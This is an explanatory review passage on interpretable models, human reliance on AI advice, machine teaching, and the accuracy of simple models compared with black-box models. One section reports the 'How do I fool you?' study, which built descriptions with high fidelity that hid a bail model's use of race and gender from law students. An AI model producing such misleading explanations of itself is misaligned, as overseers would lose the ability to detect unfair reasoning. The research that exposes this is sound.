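In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to an inflated price than people who could not, although readable models are supposed to help people see when the model is wrong. The price was for the twelfth apartment, which the researchers invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. Anyone who noticed the layout had good reason to estimate a much lower price.

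The eleventh apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. The two models gave the same prediction for every other apartment, but for this one the two-input model predicted about $1.2 million and the eight-input model about $1.1 million. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. Among those with a model, people who could see the weights made larger errors than people who could not, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

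Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to information overload. A screen full of weights and products takes attention away from the apartment, so people overlook the third bathroom. They also suspected that people's guesses about the model's prediction influenced their own estimates, because in the first two experiments the guesses stayed on the screen while people made those estimates. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed low, which may have pulled their own estimates down to a more sensible level.

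In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead, and showing the weights did no detectable harm. This result fits both explanations, because people had looked at each apartment before the weights could distract them and also had a different number on the screen.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore dropped the guesses about the model. Everyone used the two-input version, with its weights either visible or hidden. For two odd apartments, half of each group also saw a red warning to take the unusual numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. One was the invented apartment from before. The other also had one bedroom and three bathrooms but only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million.

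Without the warning, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who could not, so the harm did not depend on the earlier guesses. With the warning, both groups departed further from the model. The difference between them disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one, though some harm may have remained there.

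These results fit the overload account but don't prove it. If the amount of information on the screen were the problem, eight visible weights should have done more harm than two, but the number of inputs made no clear difference on the invented apartment. Perhaps visible weights also persuade people, because seeing that each bathroom adds $350,000 explains the high price. The warning gave people a reason to question that price. Either way, the warning is a simple remedy if the designer can identify unusual cases automatically.

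The groups received the same advice, so any difference between them must come from the display. But this also means the experiments never compared a simple model with a complex one. The hidden "black box" was a linear formula too, and it made the same mistake about bathrooms. A more flexible model might have learned from past sales that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, leaving no error to catch. It might also have made other errors that are harder to anticipate. The forecasting experiment has the same limitation. The fashion experiment used two different models, but the employees knew that colleagues had helped build one of them.

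### Newer experiments

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a model that is readable only in its last step. A neural network first looks for six named features, or "concepts", such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird. A small formula then turns the six results into a verdict. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow. The model was right on eight of every participant's ten items. The table shows how often people's own answers were right:

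| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three groups with a model could be due to chance in both studies. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who could see the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. This contradicts the apartment results, although the pool included only six such emails. The bird study found no significant benefit of this kind.

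The two displays may have had different effects because people could check only one of them. They could read an email to check whether it contained no time pressure, as the model had found, but they couldn't look at an apartment to check whether a bathroom was worth $350,000. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but it would also fit *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which reports that people inspecting product images for defects performed better with explainable AI than with a black box, and worked just as fast. Those people could check the images for each defect themselves.

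People largely used the concepts as intended. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But in both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. People who saw the concepts didn't trust the system more than those who didn't see them. Those who changed at least one concept were less inclined than the verdict-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. They had seen some of its faults, so their lower opinion may have been justified.

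Written explanations seem to help mostly when the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting the advice into separate recommendations for different kinds of data did make people override wrong advice less often, much as showing the model's weights did in the apartment experiment.

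There is much less evidence about professionals. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed include 16 with paid online workers and only one with a system's actual users. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept model for skin disease to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. The model was right on 70% of the images, and the participants, who could see its verdicts and concepts, were right on 78%. Nobody saw the verdict alone, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

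The doctors agreed with the model's original verdict 66% of the time on images where they changed a concept, compared with 82% on the other images. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy justified. But doctors presumably change concepts when they already doubt the verdict, which would produce the same pattern.

The doctors' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but the model's verdicts did not improve. The researchers think this is because the model weights the concepts differently than a person would. A user can therefore correct the concepts and still get a wrong verdict.

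The same paper includes a study of 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the concepts raised the share of right moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one, but each group had only 13 players.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interpretable aid with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. They became significantly more confident in their decisions, but not significantly more accurate in their diagnoses. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, making doctors more confident without making them more accurate is a poor result for a tool meant to help them judge when to rely on it.

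The newer experiments therefore support the older finding that showing people how a model works does little for their overall accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that an AI's predictions improved people's decisions, but its evidence on whether explanations helped further was inconclusive. The apartment experiments show that seeing a model's workings can make people worse at catching its errors, though the email study suggests that this doesn't always happen.

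### When the explanation is not the model

Many developers keep a complex model and then produce a simpler description of it for users. They usually check the description by its fidelity, the share of cases in which its prediction matches the model's. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that a description with high fidelity can still mislead.

Researchers first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. It was a short, readable list of rules, one of which classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was 83% accurate.

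Next, 41 of the students saw either these rules or one of three descriptions of them, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A description with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| A description with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
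| A description with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students answered a question about trust but made no bail decisions, so the result doesn't show how they would have used the model's advice.

A description can leave out race and still match the model's predictions because other facts carry much of the same information. In the extreme case, suppose that facts A and B always have the same value and the model uses only B. A description that uses only A will match every prediction, so comparing predictions on such cases can't reveal the difference. A simple description of a complex model is therefore not the same as a simple model. It may match nearly every prediction while giving the wrong reasons, and what happens to people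 still depends on the facts the model actually uses.

Nearly all of the few students who saw the actual rules rejected the model, whereas seeing the weights had made people worse at noticing that the model had overpriced an apartment. But the students were judging the model as a whole and could read its fault in the rules, while the apartment participants had to notice that the formula did not suit one particular case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weights as the students used the rules. They saw that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments accordingly, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Readable workings may therefore be more useful to someone who inspects a model before people use it than to someone who has to act on its predictions one at a time.

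Even an explanation built into a model can be wrong about what the model uses. Some image classifiers identify a bird by comparing its parts with typical examples and report how much each part contributed. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, changed several of these classifiers to process each part without the rest of the image. Accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. The original classifiers had been using other areas of the image that their explanations did not mention.

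An imitation of a complex model can still be useful for some purposes. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weighting model to copy a neural network that detected fake reviews. People who practised with the copy's weights became significantly better at editing reviews to shift the network's prediction. They could test each suggestion by making the edit and seeing how the prediction changed, whereas the law students couldn't test the claim that race played no part.

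Lakkaraju and Bastani had six more students question the model using a tool that could, for example, describe how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. Users choose what to ask, so a fault that nobody thinks to ask about could stay hidden.

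## Can what a model knows be taught to people?

In most of the experiments above, people could see a model's output. People can also learn something from a model and use it when they don't have the output. Some rules are short enough to memorize in full, and people may learn a lesson or two from a larger model that they can apply themselves. People who leave the predicting to a model can learn which predictions to doubt.

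### How many examples does a rule take?

Suppose a clinic treats every patient whose test result is above a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, and a trainee must work out the cut-off from past cases. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a rule of this kind to compare ways of learning. To locate the cut-off to within 0.001, a trainee who sees random patients needs about 1,000 cases. A trainee who can choose which results to ask about needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, an untreated patient just below it and a treated patient just above it.

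Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a general measure. Take a class C of possible rules. A teaching sequence for rule c is a set of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest such sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

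If cut-offs come in steps of 0.001, the teaching dimension is two. The class of all possible ways to label n cases "yes" or "no" is at the other extreme, with a teaching dimension of n. One case's label gives no information about any other's, so if the teacher leaves out a case, two rules still fit the examples. Describing the rule in words wouldn't help, because it takes n yes-or-no answers to pick out one of 2ⁿ labellings.

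Most rules are somewhere in between. The last column below is for 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, except in the third row:

| Rule | Examples needed | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if r particular facts are all present | r + 1 | 4 when r = 3 |
| The same, but some facts may have to be absent | r + 2 | 5 when r = 3 |
| Yes if d measurements are all within set ranges | 2d + 2 | 8 when d = 3 |
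| A list of facts to check in order, where the first one present decides | Between n and 2n − 1 | 20 to 39 |
| Any labelling of all combinations of n facts | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

For the rule in the first row, the teacher shows one "yes" patient who has only the three relevant facts, which proves that no other fact is necessary. The teacher then shows three "no" patients, each missing a different one of those facts, which proves that all three are necessary.

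A short rule can take many examples to teach, because the number needed depends on which other rules the learner considers possible. In an example from Goldman and Kearns, the learner knows that the answer is "yes" either for every case or for all but one. With 100 patients, a teacher conveying "treat everyone" must show all 100, since any patient left out could be the exception. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that for formulas built from "and" and "or", even ones of moderate length, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

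These results assume that the learner knows the class of rules in advance, an assumption that *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) states explicitly in its model. For example, if a rule has the form "A and B, or C and D", examples can prove that another alternative is necessary but not that there are no more, so Goldman and Kearns have to assume that the learner knows how many there are. People rarely know that much. A trainee who sees two patients on either side of a cut-off may wrongly conclude that the clinic decides by age.

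The teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues consider teaching the rule y = 2x with one example. A learner who takes examples at face value needs only x = 1, y = 2. A cautious learner who shrinks every estimate towards zero might conclude from that example that y = x, so the teacher would have to show x = 1, y = 4 to teach y = 2x. Exaggerating an AI's confidence to people who discount it works the same way. Zhu and colleagues note that using false labels may raise ethical questions in education.

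### Rules short enough to memorise

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for building rules that people can memorise, called "select, regress and round".

To select, the analyst starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, stopping at a small number such as five. To regress, the analyst fits a logistic regression to those inputs alone, with a penalty that pulls weak weights towards zero. To round, the analyst rescales the weights so that the largest becomes a small whole number M, usually 3, and rounds the rest:

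points = round(M × weight / largest weight)

For example, weights of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.15 would scale to 3, 1.75 and 0.375, then round to 3, 2 and 0 points, so the last input would drop out.

Jung and colleagues applied this to decisions about bail, using 165,000 non-violent cases from an American city. After an arrest, a judge either releases the defendant or sets bail, and the legal question is whether the defendant will return to court. The five-input version of the rule gave points for unstable housing and for the type of defence attorney. The researchers thought people could object to these inputs, since points for housing could hurt poorer defendants. After talking to prosecutors, they kept only age and missed court dates:

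| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date has 1 + 2 = 3 points and is released, while a 25-year-old with the same record has 4 points and faces bail.

The judges released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would have released 79%, with 13.0% missing a date. The rule did about as well as a random forest, a complex model that used all 64 available inputs. The judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges also released young defendants with two or more missed dates about as often as older defendants with one, even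 though the older group was much less likely to miss court again.

The 13.0% figure is partly a prediction, because nobody knows what defendants would have done if the rule had released them when a judge had set bail. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants, and their estimate is too low if judges noticed warning signs that weren't in the records. But when the researchers repeated the calculation for each judge separately, the result stayed at about 12% to 14%, even for judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases and whose defendants' outcomes were therefore mostly known.

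This is good evidence that the rule predicts missed court dates better than judges do, but because no judge used the rule, it is not evidence that judges would do better after learning it. They might overrule it, just as the Tapestry employees overruled a three-week average that worked, thinking they could improve on it.

### A points score in hospital

Rounding a rule's weights to whole points can make its probabilities inaccurate. In a logistic model, each point adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a patient has three risk factors, each with a true weight of 0.6, and the log-odds start at −3. The patient's risk should be 23%, but if the analyst rounds each weight up to one point, the predicted risk is 50%. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by looking up how often past defendants with the same total missed court. For a total of 3, the rate was 20%.

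Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding altogether. Their method, RiskSLIM, searches small whole numbers directly for the points that minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × sᵢ)) + C × (number of inputs used)

Here sᵢ is the total for case i, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term penalises probabilities that are far from the outcomes. The second adds a penalty C for every input, which keeps the score short. The search is slow, but if it finishes, no other set of points within the same limits can fit the data better. If the resulting score is still poor, the cause is limits that are too strict, not clumsy rounding. The extra work may not always improve accuracy. When Jung and colleagues compared their rules with those of SLIM, a related method for yes-or-no decisions, the two were equally accurate on average.

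RiskSLIM produced a score called 2HELPS2B, which hospitals use to decide how long to monitor a patient's brain activity. Some very ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions, and only an electroencephalogram (EEG) reveals them. According to The Hospitalist, the developers used 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals and 24 candidate inputs. The score had an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7%. A specialist reads the first hour of the recording and adds up the points:

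| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of three named repeating patterns | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second (with one exception) | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Very brief bursts that may be the start of a seizure | 2 |

QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* lists the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for totals of 0 to 5, and above 95% for 6 or 7. These risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)), so the model consists of six numbers and a constant of −3. The arithmetic is easy, and people can learn from the score how much each pattern matters, but recognising the patterns takes years of training.

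Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added the score and its recommended monitoring time to EEG reports at three Texas hospital campuses. Many of the doctors who received these reports had little training in reading EEGs. The table gives the average monitoring time for patients with low scores:

| Score | Recommended | Before | After |
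|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26 hours |

The researchers aimed for a 30% reduction in monitoring time and report 22.5%, but that figure matches the fall from the month with the longest monitoring to the month with the shortest. The averages in the table imply a reduction of about 15%, or 19% after allowing for the higher scores of the later patients. None of the 101 low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, and none had a visible one later in their stay, although the doctors could have missed a seizure that only an EEG would detect. VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score*, a summary of a 2025 conference talk, also reports that low-risk patients were monitored for fewer hours, with no missed seizures.

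Doctors monitored patients with a score of 0 for 16 hours, even though the report recommended one. Most of the low-risk patients monitored for more than 24 hours had suffered a cardiac arrest, and doctors may have kept the EEG running to judge their chances of recovery. QxMD warns that the score doesn't apply after a cardiac arrest. The Texas study had no control group and didn't ask doctors to predict seizures themselves, so it can't show whether the score predicts them better than doctors do.

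### One tip from a large model

Many models are too complex to turn into a points table, but part of what they contain may still be worth teaching. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) looked for the single most useful sentence to teach. Participants managed a virtual kitchen in which a chef, a sous-chef and a server had to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef was good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, and the server was the reverse. Participants could learn how fast each worker was only by trying them on tasks, and sometimes did best by leaving a worker idle until a more suitable task came up.

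The researchers first used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to estimate a value Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. Q(s, a) is the best total result still possible after taking action a in situation s. They then recorded how people played without help. For each candidate tip of the form "in this situation, do that", they went through the recorded games, replaced the player's action with the tip's wherever the tip applied, and added up the Q values. They chose the tip with the highest total.

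Choosing tips by how often people depart from the best strategy would produce different ones. Suppose one mistake happens once a game and adds three steps, while another happens four times a game and adds half a step each time. The second is more frequent, but correcting it saves only two steps a game, while correcting the first saves three.

In the easier version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds. Those given the tip "Chef should never plate" finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, when the best possible was 20. In that round, 35% of them played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% of those given another tip or none.

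In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with all three workers and four more after the chef had left. For those four rounds, they saw one of three tips or none:

| Tip | Where it came from | Perfect last round |
|---|---|---|
| Server should cook twice | The values from reinforcement learning | 19% |
| Server should cook once | A vote among earlier players | Under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | The actions the best strategy used most | Under 1% |
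| None | | Under 1% |

People given the first tip did as well in their first round without the chef as people given no tip did in their fourth. The third tip was correct, since the sous-chef plates twice in the best strategy, but people given it did worse than people given no tip. It was about the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and may have distracted them from the cooking.

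Fewer players followed the best tip, which was to have the slow server cook twice, because they had just learned never to let the server cook. More followed the earlier players' tip to have the server cook once, which was wrong but closer to what they already believed. Players with no tip had the server cook once about as often as players given that tip. One player ignored the best tip at first "because it seemed counter intuitive since they're slow", then tried it and did better. The share of players who followed the best tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Players given it also became more likely to have the server chop once, another part of the best strategy that no tip mentioned.

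So the tip conveyed some of what the model had learned, though about four in five players still didn't find the best strategy. The players could try the advice, see their time and try again without risk. A doctor with a counter-intuitive tip about real patients would have less freedom to experiment, and might never see enough outcomes to be convinced. In most real jobs, nobody would know the best strategy, so Bastani and colleagues suggest extracting tips from the records of the most successful workers instead.

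Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond what human players knew, and found positions that clearly illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving these positions.

This is the best evidence that people can learn something that a complex model knows and no person taught it. But the evidence comes from four of the world's strongest chess players, and solving positions chosen to display a concept is easier than noticing during a game that the concept applies. The theory of teaching suggests why experts might be the right people to start with. A grandmaster can dismiss most explanations for a surprising move at once, so a few positions may be enough to identify the right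 one, whereas a beginner would have far more explanations to rule out.

### Learning when to rely on a model

People who keep using a model need to learn where it goes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal et al., 2019) calls the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong the model's error boundary. Bansal and colleagues studied two properties of the boundary, parsimony (how simple it is to describe) and stochasticity (how far errors happen at random), along with the number of features in the task. Their experiments showed that these properties affect both people's understanding of the AI and the human-AI team's results.

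Suppose two X-ray models are each right on 80% of images. The first is wrong on every blurred image, and 20% of images are blurred. A radiologist who learns this can read the blurred images herself and trust the model with the rest. The second is wrong on half of the images from older machines, and 40% of images come from those machines. She can still catch every error by reading all of them, but she has to read twice as many images, and the pattern is harder to spot because the model is often right on them. If the errors were scattered at random, knowing the model's accuracy would not help her choose which images to read. A less accurate model could therefore be more useful if its errors follow a simple pattern. There is still little evidence on this, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

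It is especially hard to tell where a language model will make mistakes, because it can succeed at something hard and then fail at something that looks easy. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on others. It finds that these generalisations are predictable enough to model, and concludes from this that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable language models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

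Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. People use a weak model only for 100 easy questions, and it gets 98 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it the same 100 questions and another 100 that seem no harder. It gets 99 of the first group right but only 85 of the second. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the stronger model scores 168 and the weak one 96. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the stronger model scores 40 and the weak one 80. The stronger model then does worse overall, despite being better on the questions both answered, only because people misjudged where they could trust it. The researchers expect people's generalisations to change as they get to know these models better.

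Experience doesn't always correct such misjudgements. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study by the evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The more lasting result is that professionals using the tools on their own work got even the direction of the effect wrong. Although they saw the tools produce code, they had no way to see how long the same task would have taken without them.

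Training may work better if someone chooses the examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had people solve selected examples and helped them work out what each one showed about the AI. They assumed that a person facing a new case recalls the most similar example and applies its lesson if the two are similar enough. Based on this assumption, an algorithm picked a small set of examples that covered the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A person who learns this way needs more examples when the AI's errors fall into more separate areas, which is another reason to prefer a model whose errors are clustered.

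The researchers tested the method with online workers on questions that required combining several pieces of information. Workers' performance improved when they drew the right lessons from the examples, but those workers may have been better at the task to begin with. The result also shows that even carefully chosen examples can leave some people with the wrong idea, like the trainee who thinks the clinic goes by age.

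Telling people the lesson directly would avoid that problem. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users short statements of how well an AI performs on particular kinds of cases, such as "often wrong on blurred images". Users can read such a statement in seconds, while learning the same thing from experience might take dozens of cases. But the developers must first find the weakness through testing, and they can describe it briefly only if the error boundary is simple. They would also have to test again whenever they changed the model, and users would have to unlearn the old warning, as the kitchen players had to unlearn their rule about the server.

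## How much accuracy does a simple model give up?

A bail rule with two inputs is easy to learn, but it might be less accurate than a larger model. The loss depends on the data and on what "simple" means. On most tables of records about people, transparent additive models separate cases about as well as the best black-box models. More compact models usually lose about one AUC point (0.01), so they rank one more pair of cases in 100 in the wrong order. On images, text and some tables, simple models lose far more.

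### Breiman and Rudin

In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) urged other statisticians to judge models by how well they predict. Many statisticians fitted simple equations and treated them as descriptions of how nature produces the data, often without testing them on new cases. Breiman preferred methods such as his own random forest, which fits many decision trees to slightly different versions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the person over 40?", that ends in a prediction.

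Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called this the Occam dilemma. His advice was to go for accuracy first and then try to understand the model. The forest made fewer errors than the tree on all ten of his datasets, including these five:

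| Data | Single tree, errors | Forest, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the developers of RiskSLIM, disagrees. She argued in 2019 that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and explaining them afterwards. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she argues that very small models do about as well as black boxes on most noisy tabular problems. Tabular data come in rows and columns, like hospital records. A problem is noisy if cases with identical inputs can turn out differently, which doesn't happen when identifying objects in photographs. For example, of two people with identical records, one may reoffend after release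 and the other may not, because only one of them finds a job.

Breiman's own results partly support her. On the diabetes data, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the patients, the tree was only 1.1 percentage points worse. On letters and digits, which are not noisy in this sense, the tree made about three times as many errors as the forest. The glass data fit her argument less well, because the forest was wrong 22% of the time and the tree was still 8.4 percentage points worse. But a high error rate can come from a difficult pattern or too few examples as well as from noise, and the glass data had only 214 examples.

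Rudin also thinks that Breiman compared his random forests with poor simple models. A linear model changes the score by the same amount for each year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve. CART, Breiman's tree-building method from 1984, picks one question at a time without checking whether the whole tree is the best available, but modern computers can search for the best small tree directly.

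The evidence on whether optimised trees are more accurate than ordinary ones is mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared the two on 79 classification datasets. The ordinary trees were slightly more accurate, if anything, but the optimised ones were much smaller and so easier to read.

When Breiman's article came out, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, raised a similar objection. He wrote that his models performed equally well on test data with anything from 27 to 36 inputs. His transparent scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

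### From noise to a simple model

Rudin's explanation starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with nearly the same error. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which four people describe the same incident very differently. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and Breiman found that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He saw this as a reason not to treat any one equation as a description of how nature works. With so many good models available, Rudin expects at least one to be simple.

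The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class for which

error of f ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

where θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a path from noise to a large Rashomon set and from there to a simple model.

Take two models that are wrong on 10% and 15% of cases, and suppose that noise then flips each outcome with probability ρ. A model with error e is now wrong at the rate

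e′ = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e)

If ρ is 20%, the two error rates become 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The error rates also become harder to measure, because the variance of a single error, e(1 − e), rises from 0.090 to 0.192 for the better model. On 1,000 cases, chance typically moves that model's measured error rate by 1.4 points, up from 0.9.

The higher variance makes it easier for a flexible model to fit accidents in the training data, and such a model does worse on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, every good model satisfies

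true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) × log(R / δ) + √((2σ² / n) × log(R / δ))

Here n is the number of training cases, R is the number of good models and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and δ = 5%, the limit is 6.6 points when σ² is 0.090 and 9.2 points when it is 0.192.

An analyst who tests the model on held-back cases will notice the problem and restrict the model, for example by allowing the tree fewer levels. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets. The more noise they added, the shallower the tree that did best on held-back cases.

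When a class of models is smaller, a larger share of its models are good. For decision trees, this is because allowing more levels adds bad trees faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in 19 datasets.

The last step is to show that some of the good models are simpler still. Suppose every eight-level tree has a four-level tree that makes the same prediction in 99% of cases. The shallow tree can then be at most one percentage point less accurate than the deep one. If the Rashomon set contains 50 deep trees so different that no shallow tree agrees this closely with two of them, there must be at least 50 accurate shallow trees. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops the general theory, in which a large Rashomon set guarantees, under suitable assumptions, that a simpler accurate model exists.

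The argument relies heavily on the assumption about neighbours. If every complex model had a close simple neighbour, the best one would too, and a simple model would give up little accuracy even without noise. Noise matters when only some complex models have such neighbours, because a larger set of good models is more likely to include one that does. A simple, accurate model is therefore likely on noisy data, but not guaranteed for any particular dataset. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

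Analysts can't observe the Rashomon set of a large class directly, but they can look for a sign of it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* suggests that when many different algorithms perform well on the same data, the set may be large. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give an example from credit scoring. The data came from a competition to explain black-box models of loan default, whose organisers believed that no model could be both transparent and accurate:

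| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Single tree with seven end points | about 72% | not given |

(Boosted trees are many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.) Most of these differences are no larger than the variation from one test sample to another. But the models relied on different facts. Scrambling applicants' external risk estimates increased the boosted trees' error measure by 18% and the logistic regression's by 2%. The tree with seven end points fits easily on a page, and it gave up almost no accuracy here.

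### Where simple models fall behind

The argument requires enough noise in the data and a class of simple models that can approximate the complex ones. Rudin and colleagues point out that both conditions can fail when a complicated function determines every outcome exactly. For the same reason, they expect a simple copy of a black box to lose accuracy. The black box always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise in the outputs the copy has to match.

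Images and text are the main exceptions in practice. Neural networks dominate both fields, and Rudin doesn't claim that small models can match them. The brightness of a single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture contains a chair, so a model has to combine thousands of pixels. Restricting a model's structure can also make it much less accurate, as happened when the bird classifiers described earlier had to process each part separately. But simple methods can still do well on data with little noise. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart.

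*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared several models on seven datasets using macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Data | Logistic regression | Single tree | Boosted trees |
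|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
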